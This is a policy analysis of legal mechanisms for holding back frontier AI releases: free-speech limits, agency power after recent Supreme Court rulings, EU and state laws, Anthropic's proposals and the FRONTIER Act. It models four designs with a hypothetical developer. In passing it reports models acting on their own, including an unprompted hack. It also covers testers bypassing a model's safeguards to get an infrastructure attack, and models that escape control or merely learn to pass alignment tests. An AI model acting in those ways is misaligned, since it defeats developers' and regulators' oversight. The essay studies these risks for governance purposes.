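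A model's weights are a harder case than source code, because nobody can learn an idea from billions of numbers just by reading them. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on the Bernstein case, which they read as rejecting protection for object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. But the judges left that question open, because the object code for Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was not in dispute. Researchers could also argue that they publish weights so that other scientists can study them, much as Bernstein published his program.

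The DVD case is probably the best guide for now. Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could argue that it was restricting what the model can do, such as break into computer networks, and not the opinions it might express. The government would still have to show that the restriction was no broader than necessary. This argument would be much weaker if officials objected to the political content of a model's answers.

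Some lawyers think the protection goes further. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they choose which posts to show. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) applies that reasoning to AI, arguing that if developers' choices about what a model will write are editorial choices, a law aimed at language models would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. But Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, doubted whether the same protection applies when a company leaves such choices to an AI system. A developer often cannot predict what its model will write, which weakens the comparison with a newspaper editor.

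The Fable 5 shutdown made the question urgent in 2026. The digital rights group EFF argued in the month of the shutdown that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old encryption controls. A blog essay published by the Harvard Law Review questioned whether letting someone use a model is an "export" at all. It also noted that the export rules already exempt widely distributed software, an exception it traced to First Amendment values. A court could rule for a developer on either of the essay's grounds without deciding whether a model is speech.

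speechmap, in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a blog post written with the help of Fable 5 itself, focused on the model's return. It called the safety filters that Anthropic had negotiated in private a prior restraint with no published standard and no means of review. The objection has some force even for readers who think the filters were sensible, since the filters determine which requests the model will answer.

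Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by thezvi, thought supporters of free speech needed better arguments than the slogan "code is speech". He also asked who outside the AI companies could bring a free speech case. Users might claim that a ban stops them from receiving information or creating their own work. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a language model's help.

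Even the first step of a release hold, a duty to notify the government, could face a First Amendment challenge because it forces a company to provide information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether states can make AI developers disclose how they build their models. A confidential report to a safety agency seems easier to defend than a compulsory public statement, because the company does not have to say anything to its customers.

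No court has decided whether releasing a frontier model is speech. The argument that it is speech is probably strongest for published weights and code, which resemble what Bernstein and Junger wanted to post, and weaker for a paid service that runs on the developer's own computers. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so Congress would most want to stop those releases in time, but it would also face the greatest constitutional difficulty in doing so.

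### When an agency judges its own cases

Four Supreme Court decisions since 2023 limit what an agency can do once Congress has given it the power to ban a release. They rule out some features of a possible law and leave others uncertain:

| Feature of the law | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|
| The agency bans a release by its own order | None of the four forbids it |
| The agency fines developers without a court | Forbidden if the claim resembles fraud; uncertain otherwise |
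| Judges accept the agency's reading of unclear wording | No longer allowed under general administrative law |
| The agency both investigates and decides | Allowed in principle, but companies can challenge the agency early |
| The president needs a reason to dismiss the commissioners | Forbidden, at least at an agency like the FTC |
| The agency's in-house judges have similar protection | Undecided |

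*Axon* arose after the body camera maker Axon bought a competitor and the FTC brought a case before its own administrative law judge. Axon argued that the FTC unconstitutionally combined the roles of prosecutor and judge and gave its in-house judges too much job protection. The Supreme Court held that a company can take such arguments to a federal district court immediately, because a later appeal cannot undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. It did not decide whether Axon's arguments were correct.

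The Supreme Court held in 1975, in a case about a doctor's license, that an agency does not violate due process merely by acting as both investigator and judge. A developer that sued early might therefore lose, but its lawsuit could still tie up the agency's lawyers, as such lawsuits did at the FTC before it moved its merger cases to federal court. The risk is smaller for an agency that follows EPA's procedure, because EPA bases its decision on a written notice, without holding a trial before an in-house judge.

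*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned penalties. The SEC had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of fraud, tried him before one of its own judges and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had a right to a jury because a fine meant to punish is the kind of remedy courts of law traditionally imposed, and because the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud case.

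An order to stop an activity is different because judges have traditionally issued such orders without a jury, so *Jarkesy* leaves room for an agency to forbid a release. Unlike the European Commission, though, the agency might need a court to punish a developer that ignored the order. It might still be able to impose fines itself for breaking a release hold, since no traditional lawsuit resembles that offense and an older precedent allowed agency fines for breaches of workplace safety rules. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by sending all fines to federal court, but a developer that expected years of litigation might then be more willing to take the risk Illumina took when it closed its deal early.

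*Loper Bright* (2024) ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to decide which test results make a model too dangerous to release, and judges still give weight to an agency's findings of fact. But if Congress wrote only that the agency may stop "unsafe" models, the courts would decide what that word covers.

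Vague wording is also dangerous because, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval for AI models. In 2026, the Center for American Progress similarly complained that Trump had taken control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress.

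### A regulator the president can dismiss

People who want an expert agency to decide often imagine one with some distance from politics. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could create such agencies by barring the president from dismissing their leaders without a reason such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case brought by an FTC commissioner whom Trump had removed.

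The Court held, by six votes to three, that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, so the president can dismiss them at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes writing binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies in federal court. Any release regulator would do at least one of these things. Requiring it to sue in court would not restore its independence from the president, but a judge with life tenure would decide the case.

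The same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". An independent body of experts could therefore probably advise Congress on AI models, but it could not ban a model.

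*Slaughter* does not forbid agency bans. Even before the ruling, the president could dismiss the head of EPA at will, and EPA's orders on chemicals still bind manufacturers. The ruling also allows an agency to hire experts and follow their advice. But the president could replace those experts' superiors at will, whether for refusing to stop a model or for insisting on stopping one.

Some people will see presidential control of the agency as an advantage. In Roberts's view, officials are accountable to the public only if an elected president controls them. The decision to hold back a powerful model may also affect national security. But a government may have its own dispute with a developer, as it did with Anthropic over the Pentagon's contracts. An agency under the president's control would struggle to convince the public that it had banned that company's next model solely because of test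 results.

The case for letting an agency make the final decision is therefore weaker than it was before *Slaughter*. The agency would still have more expertise than a court and might be faster, but it would no longer have the independence to substitute for a judge's.

Congress can still make political interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties. It warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. The rules also depend on the president to fill the seats, and the FTC had only two commissioners in December 2025.

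The effect of vacancies at the agency depends on what the law allows when the agency doesn't act. If a developer can release its model unless the agency objects, a president could allow every release by leaving the agency without enough members to vote. If a developer can't release a model without an agency finding, as with chemicals since 2016, the same vacancies would block every developer.

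## Designs for an AI release hold and how fast each would act

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union or the American states makes a developer wait before releasing a model. Those laws mostly require disclosure, and the few powers to stop a model apply mainly after release. Several American proposals from 2026 would let the federal government block a model, but they differ on whether a judge must approve first.

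### What current law can stop

The strongest existing power belongs to the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The official text includes the amendments of July 2026 and marks no change to this article. The power took effect on August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

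Before requesting anything, officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make its promises binding, as in merger control. But Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission and does not keep the model off the market during the talks. Christoph also doubts that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, has enough staff.

California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure and fines. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to check their claims (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires a transparency report before or at release (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Officials may therefore first see the report on the day the model is released. Illinois's SB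 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

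The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar ban. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. The attorney general could have sued (BillTrack50) for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The amended law drops the ban (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Like American merger law, both bills made the government go to court, but neither gave it a waiting period to prepare a case.

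### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating the largest developers. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would publish their test results and a regular risk report, and an independent evaluator would review that report. A government agency would then check the documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

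- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The framework leaves open whether Congress should let the agency impose these remedies itself, with fast court review, or require it to sue for them. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might get provisional remedies that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Anthropic says legislators can mix these options and could start with a lighter approach.

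An optional safeguard that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion" would greatly narrow the agency's power by preventing it from acting on its own view of the risk. If government testers found a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, the agency could act only if the paperwork or the evaluation was also defective. The framework also has no release hold, and developers would publish the document describing a new model's risks when they released the model, so the agency would usually be acting on a model that people already had.

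Anthropic is proposing rules for itself and its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The stronger criticism came in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework. This is only partly accurate because the framework left open the choice between an agency and a court, while the bill specifies a court.

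Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). No other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). That rule would probably prevent another order like the one against Fable 5.

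Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The ordinary test for an injunction weighs both sides, so the bill would set a harder test for the government than existing law does in the Justice Department's merger cases.

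Evaluators could also certify themselves under the draft, although the June framework had suggested licensing them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough", and the company has promised to revise it.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

The main alternative is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time.

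A provisional order would bind the developer on receipt and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Before the provisional order lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, and could renew the final order after making a new finding each time.

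With one exception, the bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in Washington, where it would have to show that the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The expiry dates therefore limit the Secretary less than they seem to, because the Secretary could keep a hold in place by making a new decision, without a judge's agreement.

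A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is uncertain whether that would rule out export controls like those used in June, since officials could say they were acting for another reason.

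Congress has been slow to act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action after the bill's referral to committees on July 23. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a separate bill after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). His bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call (2026), *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

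Three senators from both parties nearly proposed another bill but put it on hold. Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to stop models, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, which relayed reporting by Punchbowl.

The Cato Institute objected on free-speech grounds to a federal bill that relies on independent auditors. It feared that disclosure duties, compliance costs and strict auditors would together push developers to narrow what their models may output. Cato suggested limiting the rules to a short list of catastrophic harms. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act already limit their blocking powers in this way.

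A more basic objection to any release hold is that it does nothing about the risks a model poses before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, warns that a developer's own staff can misuse an unreleased model, that the model can act against its developer's wishes, and that thieves can steal its weights. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, argues that a hold might even make things worse, because the developer could keep using the model to build a stronger one while outsiders knew little about either.

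For example, when that essay appeared, Anthropic had been using the first version of Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public. The author tentatively recommends delaying public release only if internal use and development slow down too, but accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse by outsiders in the short term. The FRONTIER Act addresses this objection by covering development and internal use as well as release. The four designs below cover only release.

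### One model under four designs

Suppose Rowan, an invented developer, notifies the government of a new model, Hazel, on day 0, which starts a 30-day hold. On day 25, government testers get around Hazel's safeguards, and the model writes a working attack on software that controls water pumps. The testers and lawyers need until day 29 to put their evidence in writing.

Discovering a problem that late is quite likely. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, so testers who started on day 0 would finish around day 28. Outside evaluators have often had less time. miclchen compiled public records of testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and spot-checking the results. According to that compilation, the British government's testers had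 three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

If Congress chose the American merger model, the government would have to **sue for an injunction**. If it filed on day 29, it would have until the end of day 30 to get a temporary restraining order. Rowan could release Hazel if the judge took another day to read the evidence. An order signed in time could last 28 days, until day 58, and the judge would have to rule on a preliminary injunction before it expired.

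With an **agency ban**, as in European merger control, the agency forbids the release on day 29 and Rowan has to challenge the ban in court. Rowan has almost no chance to answer the evidence before the ban, which stays in force while the court reviews it.

An **expiring order** also takes effect on day 29, but it ends after a fixed period unless a judge confirms it. Anthropic did not say how long the period should be. Assuming 21 days, the government has to persuade a judge by day 50.

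Under an **automatic freeze**, the government files a lawsuit on day 29, and the filing keeps Hazel off the market until a judge rules. Senators Hart and Scott proposed this for mergers in 1975. If the law sets no deadline, the judge might take about as long as in the FTC's merger cases, which have averaged 190 days since 2015. The comparison is reasonable because most merging firms agree to wait, so the government is in no hurry in those cases either.

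The table assumes that an appeal, or a court's first review of an agency ban, takes 200 days. The D.C. Circuit took that long, on an expedited schedule, to review the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

| | Sue for an injunction | Agency ban | Expiring order | Automatic freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps Hazel off the market after day 30 | A judge's order, if it comes in time | The agency's ban | The agency's order | The filing of the lawsuit |
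| First binding decision | Judge, by day 58 | Agency, day 29 | Agency, day 29; judge, by day 50 | Judge, about day 219 |
| Review or appeal decided | About day 258 | About day 229 | About day 250 | About day 419 |
| Burden of proof | The government must show it will probably win | Rowan must show the ban was unlawful | The government must persuade the judge | The government, but not until the later hearing |
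| If the government does nothing by day 30 | Rowan may release | Rowan may release | Rowan may release | Rowan may release |
| If the judge does not rule in time | Rowan may release | The ban continues | The order lapses and Rowan may release | The freeze continues |

The designs differ most when the judge is slow. Under a lawsuit or an expiring order, Rowan can release Hazel if the judge has not ruled by the deadline, so the government has a strong reason to present its evidence quickly. An agency ban or an automatic freeze keeps Hazel off the market until the court rules, so the government benefits from delay. Congress could fix this by giving the judge a deadline, but an automatic freeze that ended after 21 days without a ruling would be almost the same as an expiring order.

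A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would work like an agency ban at first. If the Secretary issued it on day 29, Rowan might not reach a judge until day 74. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the government little time if it applied within a 30-day hold. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk, so a problem found on day 25 might reach the Commerce Department on day 28, two days before the department would need a judge's order.

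The expiring order also fits the *Freedman* rule on censorship better than an agency ban does, because the government has to go to court promptly and prove its case there. The order's main weakness is that the judge gets only three weeks to understand a technical dispute. A judge who is not persuaded by day 50 may allow the release of a model that a longer hearing would have shown to be dangerous.

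### Counting the cost of mistakes

A simple calculation shows how these designs trade one kind of mistake for another. Every number in it is invented.

Expected cost = (chance the model is dangerous × chance it gets out anyway × days it stays available × harm per day) + (chance the model is safe × days it stays blocked × cost per day)

Assume that a model the government wants to stop has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model does $100 million of expected harm for each day it is available, and blocking a safe one costs $10 million a day. If a dangerous model does get out, the government needs 30 days to have it taken offline. The remaining assumptions depend on the design:

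| Design | Chance a dangerous model gets out | Days a safe model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sue for an injunction | 30% | 20 |
| Agency ban | 5% | 200 |
| Expiring order | 10% | 20 |
| Automatic freeze | 5% | 190 |

The lawsuit is the most likely to let a dangerous model out because the judge may not sign an order before the hold ends. The two slow designs are the least likely to do so because the court has more time to get the answer right. For the expiring order, the first half of the formula gives 20% × 10% × 30 days × $100 million, or $60 million. The second half gives 80% × 20 days × $10 million, or $160 million, for a total of $220 million.

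The same calculation for each design gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Design | Model runs on the developer's computers | Published weights | Published weights, model replaced after 73 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue for an injunction | 340 | 6,160 | 6,160 |
| Agency ban | 1,630 | 2,600 | 1,584 |
| Expiring order | 220 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Automatic freeze | 1,550 | 2,520 | 1,584 |

If the developer can take the model offline, the slow designs do by far the most harm, nearly all of it by blocking safe models for more than six months. Suing for an injunction does fairly well even though it fails most often, because each failure lasts only 30 days.

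The second column assumes that a dangerous model stays available for 1,000 days instead of 30, because nobody can recall published weights. Suing for an injunction becomes the worst design, since a single late ruling can allow years of harm. The expiring order is still the best design, but only by a small margin, and the automatic freeze would be better if the harm lasted more than about 1,360 days. The harm might fade sooner than that as defenders repair the weaknesses the model can exploit.

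**Models replaced within months.** The third column assumes that a successor replaces a blocked model after 73 days, the time between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. A 200-day ban would then cost the developer at most 73 days of the blocked model's sales. For published weights, this limit makes the agency ban and the automatic freeze cheaper than the expiring order. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, they would still cost $614 million, nearly three times as much as the expiring order.

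This result should not reassure developers. The ban looks cheaper only because the model becomes obsolete before any court rules, which makes the right to sue nearly worthless. The limit also disappears if the government objects to the successor. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover later models trained substantially on the blocked model's outputs and, unless the order said otherwise, modified versions of the blocked model.

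Release delays in Europe have sometimes lasted about as long as a model stayed the highest-ranked. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to their release in the United States. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, though programmers there could use it from the start.

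GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and withheld releases to regulation, mostly to rules on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Commission could not yet enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models during the study. Delays had generally become rarer over time, and the companies delayed none of their public releases in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. GovAI thinks the decline may be partly because regulators had clarified how data protection rules apply to language models. If a release hold had a published end date, developers would at least know how long they had to wait.

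The hold would delay releases even when officials find nothing wrong. Thirty days is 41% of the 73 days between the two Opus models, and every covered model would have to wait. The added delay would be shorter if developers notified the government while still running their own final tests, much as OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5. But officials would then be testing an unfinished version, and late changes could make their results unreliable.

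### When the evidence is thin

The calculation assumes someone can estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous, but for some risks specialists cannot yet do this with any confidence. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

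Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

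METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That review covered a different risk from the earlier one, so comparing them cannot show how much difference the extra access made.

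Better access would not solve the whole problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may have taught the model only to pass them. A judge given such scores would struggle to decide which side was right, even after a long hearing.

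When evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The government would struggle to show that Hazel was probably dangerous, and Rowan would find it just as hard to show that a ban was unreasonable. Suppose thin evidence makes the judge more likely to refuse to confirm an expiring order, which raises the chance that a dangerous model gets out from 10% to 40%. If Rowan planned to publish the weights, the expected cost would rise from $2.16 billion to $8.16 billion. An agency ban would still cost $2.6 billion in the version without early replacement.

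That comparison depends heavily on the 20% chance that Hazel is dangerous. If the real chance were 2%, the expiring order would cost about $1 billion and the agency ban about $2.1 billion. The two designs would cost the same if the chance were about 5%. No one can tell from METR's reviews whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

Congress could keep the judge's deadline but change what the government has to prove. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, it could borrow the standard from the 1976 chemicals law. The government would get an order by showing that a model might be dangerous and that too little was known to judge it. The developer could have the order lifted by supplying better tests. But for loss-of-control risks, nobody may yet know which tests would be good enough, so a temporary order could last until the model was obsolete.
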